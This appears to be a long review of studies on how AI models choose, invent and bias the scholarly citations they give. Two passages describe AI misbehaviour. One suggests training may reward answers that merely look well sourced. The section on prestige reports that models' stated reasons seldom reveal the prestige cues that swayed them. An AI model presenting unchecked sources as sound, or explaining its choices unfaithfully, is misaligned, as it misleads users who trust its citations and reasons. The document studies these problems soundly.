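Adding a request for at least two citations raised the share of the further-trained models' answers with at least one false citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. A false citation was one that was invented or did not support the claim. In base models the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but those models seldom cited anything.

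Part of the rise may occur because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one. If each citation has a 50% chance of being false, an answer with two has a 75% chance of containing at least one false citation. Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, and the rate was 28 points lower than with the request for citations. Length is therefore not the main cause, but the number of citations could be, because the longer answers contained fewer citations.

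Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase invented references most for little-cited works, but the increase was about as steep for well-known ones. Something other than rarity therefore seems to be involved. One possibility is that training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not anyone checks the sources. Naboulsi considers this unproven because a model that simply follows instructions would behave the same way. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 70 billion parameters, and may not represent the leading ones.

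Some newer models decline to supply a missing reference. Topaz and colleagues gave 26 models biomedical passages with a missing reference, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply one in 52.1% of its responses. Its invention rate was the lowest, at 10.2% with refusals counted in the total, but it invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented 13.0%.

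Declining to give a reference would not remove the bias towards famous papers. In the example at the start of this section, a model that declined whenever it could not recall a paper would invent nothing, but nine of its twelve references would still be famous. A user would have a more reliable list with the same bias and, with fewer fakes, would be less likely to notice that anything was missing.

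### Invention rates since 2023

In the widely cited *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short student papers on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

Later studies tested newer models but gave them different tasks. Xu and colleagues asked for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked for recent papers on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions, with search switched off.

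| Study | Models | Share of references invented |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 18% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 and 2025 | 14% to 95% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3 | 8% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3 | 27% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Grok-4 | 50% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models from 2023 to 2026 | 10% to 98% |

The rates in this table depend on the task as much as the model, so they don't establish a trend. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o invented 20% of the references in its reviews. In the two experiments by Algaba and colleagues, about 27% and 57% of its references matched no record.

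The biomedical passages may have been unusually hard. Topaz and colleagues took 50 of the 69 from published papers in which the missing reference had been invented, so there was no original to find and perhaps no suitable real paper. Even so, the five models released in 2026 invented references 35.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. Newer models seem to be better on average, but these five still invented references far too often for anyone to use them unchecked.

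Only 0.1% of the models' identifiers matched those of invented references already in print, which suggests that the models were generating new fakes and had not learned existing ones.

The newest of these models came out in May 2026. For later models, the closest evidence is from law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai legal questions, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the statute sections they cited from memory. But a country has far fewer laws than there are scholarly papers, and people often discuss the important laws, so the rate for little-cited papers could be much higher.

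### Models that can search

Models almost stop inventing references when they work from real records. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, models chose from a panel of papers, and at most 1.2% of any model's first-round citations did not match any of the papers shown.

A search tool can have the same effect if the model uses it. On the Thai legal questions, all 13 proprietary models invented almost nothing when they had one. Several small open models rarely or never called the tool, and some of these invented around 20% of the sections they cited. This may help explain why Xu and colleagues found that enabling search (along with step-by-step reasoning) did not consistently reduce invention.

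Even when models search, they give more accurate references for well-known papers. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for complete references. The models ran searches for 97% of the papers. They got 92.7% of the details right for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

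Most of the errors were omissions, and the models invented only 1.8% of the details. Search quality also mattered a great deal. For the recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of the details right and Claude 54.7%.

In this test, the models gave the correct DOI for 90% of the popular papers but only 73% of the little-cited ones. Citation databases use DOIs to connect a reference to the paper it cites, so a reference with a missing or wrong DOI may not be counted. A little-known paper can therefore be at a disadvantage even when a model cites it. The researchers named the papers, so the test can't show which ones the models would have chosen.

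## Experiments in which models choose among real papers

A model that chooses from a list of real papers does not have to remember titles and has little opportunity to invent them. Researchers can give every paper the same chance of appearing on the list and can hide or change the signs of prestige. Such experiments come closest to isolating a model's own preferences, but they leave out the searching and ranking that determine which papers a real tool can choose from.

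### A hundred and twenty papers on one topic

Alemohammad and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded obscure papers and the field's classics. They kept the real titles and abstracts, but gave each paper an invented author surname and a random year, and hid its citation count and where it was published.

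Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts. Half the prompts asked for a short literature review and half for an article arguing a position, always on knowledge distillation or model compression in general. Each prompt came with a random panel of 30 papers and a limit of ten citations. Most answers used all ten.

Each model therefore received 3,600 entries, about 30 per paper, and made about 1,200 citations, an average of ten per paper. If a model chose at random, the twelve most-cited papers would average between 15 and 16 citations each, which gives the 15.6% share mentioned earlier.

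| Model | Citations going to its twelve most-cited papers | Papers it never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

All eleven models were well above the random figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited each of its twelve most-cited papers about 30 times. A typical paper appeared about that often, so the model must have cited those twelve nearly every time they appeared. It never cited 15 other papers. If a model chose at random, a given paper would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of going uncited through all 120 prompts.

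The limit of ten citations matters a great deal. In a pilot without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers could not distinguish the models' choices from random ones. The models may still have had preferences, but citing so many papers would have left little room for them to show. If a model cites 25 of the 30 papers each time, even a paper it always cites gets only a fifth more citations than average. The result therefore applies much more to short reviews and reports, where space for citations is limited, than to exhaustive bibliographies.

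### Eleven models and, mostly, one expert

The comparison with eight specialists was meant to test whether the models concentrated their citations on certain papers because those papers deserved more. The specialists' favourite papers received almost exactly the share of citations expected by chance. On the same 53 panels, the models gave between 24.5% and 31.9% of their citations to their own favourites.

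The specialists had only selected papers, while the models had also written articles, so the researchers reran the models and asked only for a list. The top papers' share then ranged from 22.9% to 34.5%, and two of the models left 53 of the 120 papers uncited. Writing an argument evidently did not cause the concentration.

Pooling several people's choices can hide individual preferences that offset each other. This is a minor concern here because one specialist did most of the panels, and that person's choices also matched chance when analysed alone. The other seven people's choices add little evidence because each paper appeared only about three times in their panels, too few to reveal anything but a very strong preference.

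It is also odd that an expert's choices looked random. The pool included papers on learning to play Minecraft and on privacy guarantees for graph neural networks, neither of which is an obvious choice for a general review of knowledge distillation. A careful reader would presumably pass over such papers repeatedly. Yet when the researchers split the specialists' panels into two halves, the papers favoured in one half were no more popular than the rest in the other. Perhaps the main specialist varied the choices on purpose, or did not read all 30 abstracts closely each of the 41 times. The comparison shows that a knowledgeable person need not choose as the models do, but it is only weak evidence that the papers were equally worth citing.

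### One ranking, shared by eleven models

The models concentrated their citations on largely the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues scored each paper for each model by taking the percentage of its appearances in which the model cited it and subtracting the percentage expected by chance. A paper cited in 24 of 30 appearances, for example, would score 80 − 33 = 47. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for random noise. Correlations were nearly as high between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

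The researchers then calculated the single set of 120 scores that, when scaled to fit each model, best reproduced the scores of all eleven models (the first principal component). This set accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation, and the next best pattern for less than 10%. The models therefore differed more in how strongly they applied the ranking than in the ranking itself. This is called citation monoculture, in which different models choose the same narrow set of papers.

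The models also agreed on individual papers more often than they would have if they had chosen independently. All eleven cited the same paper in the same panel 2.5% of the time, and all eleven ignored a paper 19% of the time. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers, these rates would have been about five in a million and about 1%.

When the researchers repeated GPT-5 mini's run with the same panels, its scores for the 120 papers hardly changed, but about three of the ten papers in a typical bibliography were different. A user who asks the same question twice will therefore see some variety and could easily conclude that the model doesn't consistently favour certain papers.

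Some evidence suggests that models agree beyond this one topic. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 questions from 25 areas of computer science, each with ten candidate papers from which the model had to recommend one. On average, a pair of models picked the same paper 43.9% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. The three most advanced models, from three different companies, agreed with each other 61% to 63% of the time. Part of this agreement is probably good judgement, since some candidates must have answered the question better than others.

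### Why mixing models helps so little

Asking several models instead of one does little to avoid a model's favourite papers, because the models seem to share many of them. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated the effect by counting the papers that two bibliographies have in common. Two bibliographies of ten papers chosen at random from separate panels share about 0.8 papers on average. Two from the same model share about 1.3, an excess of about 0.5. When the bibliographies came from all eleven models in equal proportions, the excess fell to 0.36, a reduction of 28%.

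A rough calculation shows why. The correlation of about 0.7 between models implies that about 70% of the excess comes from favourites they share and 30% from favourites specific to each model. With eleven models in the mixture, two bibliographies come from the same model only one time in eleven, so the model-specific part shrinks from 30% to about 3%. The shared part stays at 70%, which leaves 73% of the excess, close to the 72% the researchers found. Adding another hundred models of the same kind would remove at most three more percentage points.

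Equal proportions are not the best mixture, so the researchers also searched for the proportions that would reduce the excess most. They chose the proportions using half of the prompts and tested them on the other half, because a mixture looks better than it is on the prompts used to design it. The best mixture still had about 55% of the average model's excess.

Even this improvement had little to do with variety. Of the eleven models, the best mixture used only the three with the weakest preferences. The best single model kept about 60%. A user who wanted a less concentrated bibliography would therefore gain more by switching to that model than by adding others to it. But low concentration is a poor goal by itself, since a model that picked papers blindly would have no excess.

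### What the models respond to

Because authors, years and journals were disguised, the models had to choose mainly by title and abstract. They could have used these to assess each paper, or to identify it from their training text as one that was often cited.

Each of the eleven models rewrote all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini repeated the whole task with each rewritten set, to test whether its scores depended on memorised wording. Four of the sets replaced nearly all the phrasing but kept the meaning and approximate length, and GPT-5 mini's scores on these correlated at 0.96 or higher with its original scores. The correlation was lowest, at about 0.92, for two sets in which the rewriting model had condensed the abstracts and lost some of their content. GPT-5 mini was evidently responding to the meaning of the abstracts.

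A second test checked whether the models were responding to a record's text or to its other features. The researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record, which kept its own false surname, year and places in the panels. Citation rates moved almost completely with the text for both GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini. A title and abstract cited in 80% of appearances, for example, would have largely kept that rate in the new record, which suggests that the models were not responding mainly to the surname or position.

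The text accounted for about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's scores. About 5% came from the invented surname and year, mostly the surname, which the researchers had assigned at random. They found no link between the scores and a surname's length or first letter. The effect is small, but it suggests that a model's choices can depend on a name that carries no information about the paper.

The best clue to what in the text influenced the models is that they seemed to favour core methods over applications. The researchers counted words typical of distillation methods, such as "teacher", "student" and "distill", and subtracted the count of words that suggest an application, such as "speech", "video" and "medical". This index correlated at 0.54 with the models' shared ranking and at 0.26 with the specialists' choices. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was at the favoured end, and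 a paper on 3D object detection was at the other.

This explanation is tentative, because the researchers devised the index after the experiment and it accounts for only 29% of the variation in the shared ranking. The preference may also be reasonable, since the prompts asked about distillation in general and a reviewer with room for ten papers might well choose a paper about the method over one that applies it to speech. But even if each choice is defensible, the total effect could be harmful, because researchers who work on applications would lose citations in every review if every tool made the same choice.

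Neither test rules out that a model recognises a paper by its ideas. A model that has learned a technique is popular could favour the paper that introduced it, even in paraphrase. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed researchers' citing habits or share a notion of what a citable abstract looks like. Later rounds added papers written by the models. Each model still had favourites among these, but the models agreed about them much less than about real papers. This hints that their agreement about real papers depends partly on what they learned in training, though the model-written papers may also have differed less from one another.

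The experiment covers a single topic within machine learning, a field whose papers are probably plentiful in training text. It can't show whether models would agree as closely about nursing or medieval history.

### Changing the prestige and keeping the text

Jinadu and colleagues did the reverse of Alemohammad and colleagues. They kept each title and abstract fixed and changed the signs of prestige. Every candidate paper came with its place of publication, citation count and year, along with its authors' names, institutions and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

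In the main test, the researchers swapped these details between prestigious and little-known papers. For a question about analysing product reviews, for instance, they swapped the details of a paper with 767 citations from a leading conference and a paper with 60 citations from a minor publication. Across all the models, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swaps.

That figure probably overstates the effect of prestige. The researchers ran each prompt only once, on the models' default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so some of the recommendations would have changed if they had run the same prompt again. Comparing the distribution of recommendations before and after the swap is a better guide.

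| Original standing of the paper | Share of candidates | Recommendations with true details | Recommendations with swapped details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

The top papers fell by almost 20 percentage points when they lost their prestige. Random variation would have moved recommendations in every direction and left these percentages about the same. The details therefore changed at least one recommendation in five, and possibly as many as two in five.

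Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to papers that now looked more prestigious, although most should have if models follow prestige. Jinadu and colleagues attribute this to the swap, which scrambles the prestige of the whole list. The top papers' loss is easier to interpret.

Giving prestige to ordinary papers had a smaller effect. When the researchers inflated the details of middling papers and left the rest unchanged, 21.7% of recommendations changed, but the share going to middling papers rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the inflated papers slightly less often than chance would predict. That comparison is hard to interpret because Jinadu and colleagues describe one inflated paper in each list of ten but put the rate expected by chance at 25.6%, which would fit two or three inflated papers per list.

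The three advanced models were also the least affected by swaps. Their recommendations changed 22% to 27% of the time, compared with 33% to 63% for five small models that anyone can download. Part of the gap may be due to randomness, because a less consistent model would change its answer more often even without a swap.

To find out which detail mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which all ten candidates had the same title and abstract. Place of publication had the most influence, followed by the authors' h-indices and then the citation count. Institution had almost none. The pilot used only three of the small models, so the order may differ for advanced ones. Even with identical text, the five details together explained little about which candidate a model chose, so much of the choice must have come from chance or from a candidate's position in the list.

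Readers can't rely on a model's stated reasons to detect any of this. Only about 18% of the models' explanations mentioned prestige. Firmly telling models to ignore prestige reduced the share of explanations that mentioned it from 31.6% to 7.6%, but reduced the share of recommendations that changed after a manipulation only from 44.2% to 31.4%.

### When a journal's name is useful information

A preference for certain journals can be reasonable. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which twelve models chose between papers with the same content but different journal or conference labels. They chose the paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Their choices thus depended on whether a journal was likely to publish good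 work on the subject, as a human reader's would.

The models also showed signs of following prestige for its own sake. Some broad journals, such as *PNAS*, ranked highly whatever the subject. When Khan and colleagues replaced the journals' names with a citation-based score, the models consistently preferred the higher score. But when two papers have the same content, even a very slight preference can decide the choice, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the models would choose a paper from a famous journal over a better one.

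*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested that trade-off. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels or scholarly papers and selected from the results. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers then compared pairs of results in which one met an extra requirement and the searching model had selected only one of the two.

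| Website of the worse result | Website of the better result | How often models chose the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Disfavoured | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Disfavoured | Favoured | 2% |

These are medians across all three kinds of search, and the sources are websites, not journals. In scholarly search alone, all twelve models selected results from the most common scholarly site more often than equally suitable results from an average site, by 16 to 34 percentage points. In all three kinds of search, models also selected the same result more often when the researchers relabelled it with the name of a favoured site, so the name itself had an effect.

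A website may still give a model information that the list of requirements leaves out, such as how reliable the site's contents are. Song and colleagues found that the preference weakened when they supplied information missing from the results, which suggests that models use the source to fill gaps in the information they have. The authors whom Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed seem to have used citation counts in a similar way when they rated papers. An abstract leaves many such gaps, because it seldom shows how carefully the authors did the work.

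### Men's and women's names

A preference for one gender is harder to defend than a preference for certain journals, because an author's name is a much worse guide to quality. *Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested four models from 2024 on the reference lists of 660 articles in 22 fields. The references were real, but the authors' names were invented and either all male or all female. Each model was shown 20, 30 or 48 references at a time and, in most tests, had to choose the ten most relevant. Each reference appeared with men's names in some lists and women's names in others, so every paper could be compared with itself.

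When one gender outnumbered the other in a list, GPT-4o tended to favour men. The gap was largest when the names were in the minority. GPT-4o chose references with men's names in mostly female lists about 9% more often than references with women's names in mostly male lists. If a reference had a one-in-three chance of selection on average, that would mean about 35% for men's names and 32% for women's. When the names were in the majority, the gap was about 2%.

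Two Claude models instead tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the list. For Claude Sonnet, the advantage was about 4% whether men or women were the majority. In a field where most authors are men, this would increase men's share of citations even though the model has no general preference for them.

None of the four models showed a significant gender difference when the list was evenly split. This is puzzling for GPT-4o, because a simple preference for men's names should appear there too. Either the preference depends on some feature of unbalanced lists or the evenly split test missed it.

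Tian and colleagues found no significant gender difference, but their lists were too short to reveal a bias as small as the few percent found here, so the results don't conflict.

### How text and prestige combine

Models follow prestige when they can see it and still concentrate on a few papers when they can't. A single model can have both tendencies. For example, a model choosing between two papers on school start times, a general study of sleep and grades and a case study of one rural district, might prefer the general study by four to one when the journals are hidden, because of its abstract. The same model might also be four times as likely to choose a paper over a rival when it sees a famous journal's name on that paper.

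| Journals shown to the model | Chooses the general study | Chooses the case study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| Famous journal for the general study | 94% | 6% |
| Famous journal for the case study | 50% | 50% |

Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the first row. It detects the preference for one abstract over the other by comparison with random choice, which would pick each 50% of the time. Jinadu and colleagues' experiment detects the effect of the journal by comparing the second and third rows, which have the same abstracts. The first experiment varies the abstract and holds the journal constant, and the second does the reverse, so a finding in one does not count against the other.

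Real tools usually receive both the text and the details. If papers on core methods also tend to appear in better-known journals, the two preferences will reinforce each other, as in the second row. If applied work appears in those journals just as often, the preferences will partly cancel out.

The experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so they can't show whether models' preference for prestige or for particular abstracts is stronger. The balance may shift toward the abstracts as models improve. The most advanced models in Jinadu and colleagues' study were the least sensitive to prestige, and the smallest and oldest models in Alemohammad and colleagues' study had the weakest preferences for particular abstracts. If both patterns hold, hiding journals and citation counts will become less effective at spreading citations more widely, because more of the concentration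 will come from models' preferences for particular text.

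## Evidence on the language and country of sources

In the school example, the tool missed a Korean article because its index did not contain it. Even with the article in the index, the tool could have missed it because the user asked in English. The search software might also match an English question poorly to Korean text, or the model might cite an English paper with the same findings instead. Experiments have found losses from each of these causes, and the largest seem to occur during the search. But nearly all of these experiments used Wikipedia or other web pages, so their results may not apply to scientific papers.

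### What researchers publish and cite

A tool with no preference for English would still cite mostly English papers. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, examined 87.6 million publications from 1990 to 2023, using the bibliographic databases Dimensions and OpenAlex. In Dimensions, the English share of publications fell from 94% in 1990 to 86% in 2023, partly because the database now covers more journals in other languages. Yet 98.9% of all references were to English documents. A tool that cited English work 97% of the time would cite it more often than a random draw from the database would, but less often than human authors do.

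Authors also favour sources in the language they write in. More than a quarter of the references in Indonesian-language articles are to other Indonesian-language publications, although Indonesian accounted for only 2.7% of publications even in 2023. Articles in English cite almost only English work, but that is roughly what the English share of the literature would predict.

The right baseline also depends on the field. In French-language social science and humanities journals, typically about half the references are to English documents, so a list that was 99% English would be very unusual there.

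Pradier and colleagues warn that their figures overstate the dominance of English. The databases mislabel some papers as English, record fewer citations for non-English publications and omit many local journals.

### What the indexes contain

The index a tool searches largely determines which non-English papers it can find. *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020) found that English documents made up 96% of Web of Science, 90% of Scopus and 86% of Dimensions. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus had a match in Web of Science.

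AI tools often rely on other indexes. According to *Eliot* (2026), Scholar Labs searches Google Scholar, and Undermind, a similar tool, searches a collection from Semantic Scholar. The 2020 comparison included neither index, so its percentages can't be applied to these tools.

OpenAlex covers languages much more evenly than Web of Science, but its language labels are unreliable. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024) checked 6,836 articles by hand and found that the labels overstate the share of English. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, explains that one cause is that some journals publish articles and abstracts in more than one language.

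OpenAlex's language labels can be very inaccurate for particular languages. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) compared about 5.9 million papers that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. Chinese was the fifth most common language by Web of Science's labels, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the papers as Chinese. Anyone who used OpenAlex's labels to count the languages a tool cites would therefore overcount English, even if the tool had no bias.

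### The language of the question

Search software tends to return documents in the language of the question. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) wrote documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. They produced each document in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and asked the same questions in all five languages. Eight embedding models then ranked the documents. On average, 68% of the top ten were in the language of the question, compared with about 20% if language had made no difference.

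A question in Hindi brought up mostly Hindi documents, so this is not a preference for English as such. When no documents were available in the language of the question, several of the embedding models favored English ones, but two models from the company Voyage favored Arabic ones.

Sharma and colleagues also tested language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, by giving them two partly contradictory documents in different languages. The models answered from the document in the question's language 42% of the time and from the other document 30% of the time. When neither document was in the question's language, the models tended to use the one in the language with more text online. These models are now more than two years old.

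Keyword search is worse than embedding-based search at finding documents in other languages because it needs the same words in the question and the document. In *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025), a keyword method returned mostly documents in the question's language, while an embedding method returned documents in other languages far more often. Embedding models also differ in how evenly they treat languages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that one model returned too few Chinese and Russian documents and another was more even.

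### Does search favour English, or is the evidence in English?

Search may return English documents simply because they contain the answers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, using about 2,700 general-knowledge questions that were translated from English and have answers in Wikipedia. The English edition contained the known answer passage for 73% of the questions. Six other editions, including the German, Japanese and Arabic ones, each contained it for 0.5% to 1.4%.

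Searching in English helps when a collection is this lopsided. When the researchers replaced Korean questions with English versions, the share of questions with the answer in the top 50 results rose from 16% to 25%.

Park and colleagues took an existing measure of language preference and adjusted it statistically for where the evidence was and for topics tied to one region. Before the adjustment, English was the favoured language for questions in five of the seven other languages tested. Afterwards, it was the favourite only for French, Italian and Spanish questions. For Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese questions, the favourite was the language of the question, and for Korean questions it was Japanese, by a very small margin.

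They conclude that the preference for English largely results from where the evidence is. That may go too far, because they adjusted for, among other factors, each language's share of the top 50 results, and a genuine preference for English would increase English's share. The adjustment could therefore remove some of the bias they were trying to measure.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, used the same search model and an overlapping set of questions but reached a less reassuring conclusion. They studied reranking, in which a second model picks the best five of the 50 passages the search returned. Most of the selected passages were in English or the language of the question (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "around 60%"). To see what the reranker had missed, they had a language model answer each question from the passages in one language at a time, and kept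 the best answer. This raised one model's average score from 49 to 64 out of 100, and the best answers came from many languages.

However, the best of several attempts would beat a single attempt even if the reranker had no language bias. Wang and colleagues also split credit equally when several languages gave equally good answers, so easy questions made the useful evidence look more widely spread across languages. The 15-point gain is best treated as an upper limit on the loss caused by language bias in reranking.

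### The same document in two languages

*Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful experiment on which sources a model itself chooses to cite. The researchers took everyday questions from a Reddit forum and English web pages that people had collected to answer them. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short report on each question, and the researchers kept 792 sentences whose citations passed two checks. They then showed a model the documents and one of these sentences, and tested whether it would cite the correct document.

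Next they replaced the correct document with a machine translation and left the others in English. The content stayed the same apart from any translation errors, so a model unaffected by language should have cited the translation as often as the original. They repeated this for eight languages and six models that anyone can download.

| Language of the correct document | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Aya 23 8B |
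|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 86% | 60% |
| Spanish | 80% | 76% | 49% |
| Korean | 78% | 69% | 42% |
| Swahili | 74% | 67% | 22% |

Accuracy fell for every model and language. The average drop ranged from 8 percentage points for Spanish to 24 for Swahili, and it was largest when the document was in the middle of the list.

A drop in accuracy may reflect a model's failure to recognise that a Swahili document supports an English sentence, rather than a preference for English documents. Ki and colleagues helped to separate these explanations by translating all the other documents into the same language as well, which left no English document to prefer. Averaged over all the models and languages, the gap shrank only from 13 points to 9. About two-thirds of the gap therefore seems to come from difficulty in matching text across languages, and at most a third from a preference for English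 documents.

Translation errors probably contribute too. With a second translation program, Llama's accuracy for Arabic documents fell from 67% to 21%. The researchers argue against this explanation because an automatic score of translation quality had almost no correlation with accuracy, but the score may not reflect the errors that affect accuracy.

The preference for English also depended on the question being in English. When the question was in another language, 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language were most accurate with the correct document in that language and the rest in English. In another test, all six models cited documents that people had originally written in the eight languages more accurately than English translations of those documents.

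### Language against relevance

Ki and colleagues also tested whether a model would cite an irrelevant document because it was in English. One question was "How long is the Omo River?" The relevant passage gives the river's length as 760 kilometres, while the irrelevant passage names two tributaries but does not give the length.

The relevant passage has matching English and Korean versions, and both include the 760-kilometre figure. Someone who reads both languages would cite either version, since the irrelevant passage doesn't answer the question. But when the relevant passage was in Korean and the irrelevant one was in English, a model cited the irrelevant one.

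Such mistakes were uncommon. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on all 231 questions in the test:

| Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Correct citations, of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 225 |
| Korean | English | 218 |
| English | Korean | 226 |

Putting the relevant passage into Korean led to seven more mistakes. Across all 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, or about eight questions in 231. The largest drop was 17 points, for Aya 23 with Swahili. Accuracy rose slightly in six combinations.

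Ki and colleagues found that every model cited the relevant document more often than not in every language. This doesn't support their conclusion that language influences citation more than relevance does. A fairer conclusion is that models sometimes favor a document's language over its relevance, and that weaker models do so more often.

### Tools that search repeatedly

In a deep-research tool, losses in search and reading can add up. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*. They asked hard questions in English and translated the supporting documents into 11 other languages, keeping a share in English for comparison.

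The strongest system tested, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 73% of the supporting documents when all were in English and 54% when each question's documents were translated into one assigned language. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 42%. With keyword search, the share of documents it found fell from 51% to 19%. It ran more searches after the translation, but these did not make up for the loss.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on three smaller models without searching, by giving them all the supporting documents. Translation then reduced accuracy by 5 to 13 points, compared with 21 to 23 points when the models had to search, so most of the loss occurred before the models read the evidence. The systems also attributed their answers less reliably after translation, with the share of DeepSeek's citations that pointed to supporting documents falling from 86% to 71%.

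*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 puzzles that each required names from at least two languages. In one, the model had to identify a town through a church with a name only in French and a person with a name only in Serbian. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 70% of the puzzles. Searching in only some of the necessary languages accounted for 38% of the errors, and switching to the wrong language for 22%. Only 5.8% came from staying in the language of the question or falling back on English. No single language was the best one to ask in.

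These puzzles probably overstate how readily models look beyond English-language sources. A question about a Serbian church figure contains clues that foreign sources may help, but nothing in a question about school start times suggests that a useful article exists in Korean.

### From web pages to scientific papers

The best evidence on scholarly search, *CLIRudit* (Valentini, Kozlowski and Larivière, 2025), is more encouraging. The test used 16,389 articles from Érudit, a Canadian platform for humanities and social science journals. Each query consisted of three English keywords supplied by an article's authors, and the software had to find that article from its French title and abstract. The best large embedding models did about as well on the French text as search did with human translations. Keyword search was also competitive once software had translated the abstracts into English.

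Good software can therefore find relevant papers across languages, at least in French, which has plenty of text for models to learn from. But every document in the collection was in French, so the test couldn't measure whether the same software would rank a French paper below an equally relevant English one.

The matching problem may also be smaller for scientific papers than for web pages, because many non-English articles have an English abstract. Valentini and colleagues could build their test only because authors had supplied abstracts and keywords in both languages. A tool that indexes the English abstract would avoid much of the problem, although it might still have trouble reading the article. But papers contain more specialised vocabulary than the Reddit questions and Wikipedia passages used in most of the experiments, which could make matching harder.

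Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put three mental-health questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in seven languages. Answers averaged 12.3 citations in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had no citations. Perplexity gave between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so the decline is specific to certain products. The study audited consumer products for mental-health information aimed at the public, not searches of the scientific literature.

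### Research from poorer countries

The language of a source is a poor indicator of its country. Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and India publish almost entirely in English, according to Pradier and colleagues, so a tool could neglect their work without any language bias. Sources in the user's language can also come from a rich country, as in the mental-health audit, where questions in Spanish most often led to Spanish-language pages on US government sites.

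The evidence that AI tools under-cite research from poorer countries is mostly indirect. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (2015) found that both databases under-represent most countries. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) argues that citation counts therefore mainly reflect the interests of richer countries. If so, a tool that ranks papers by citation count will favour papers that match those interests, even without information about where the authors work.

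Studies of news provide more direct evidence. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that nine of the ten sites chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although many questions concerned regions where people speak other languages. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. The size of the effect could be quite different for research, because local events usually have local reporters, while work on a scientific question may come from anywhere.

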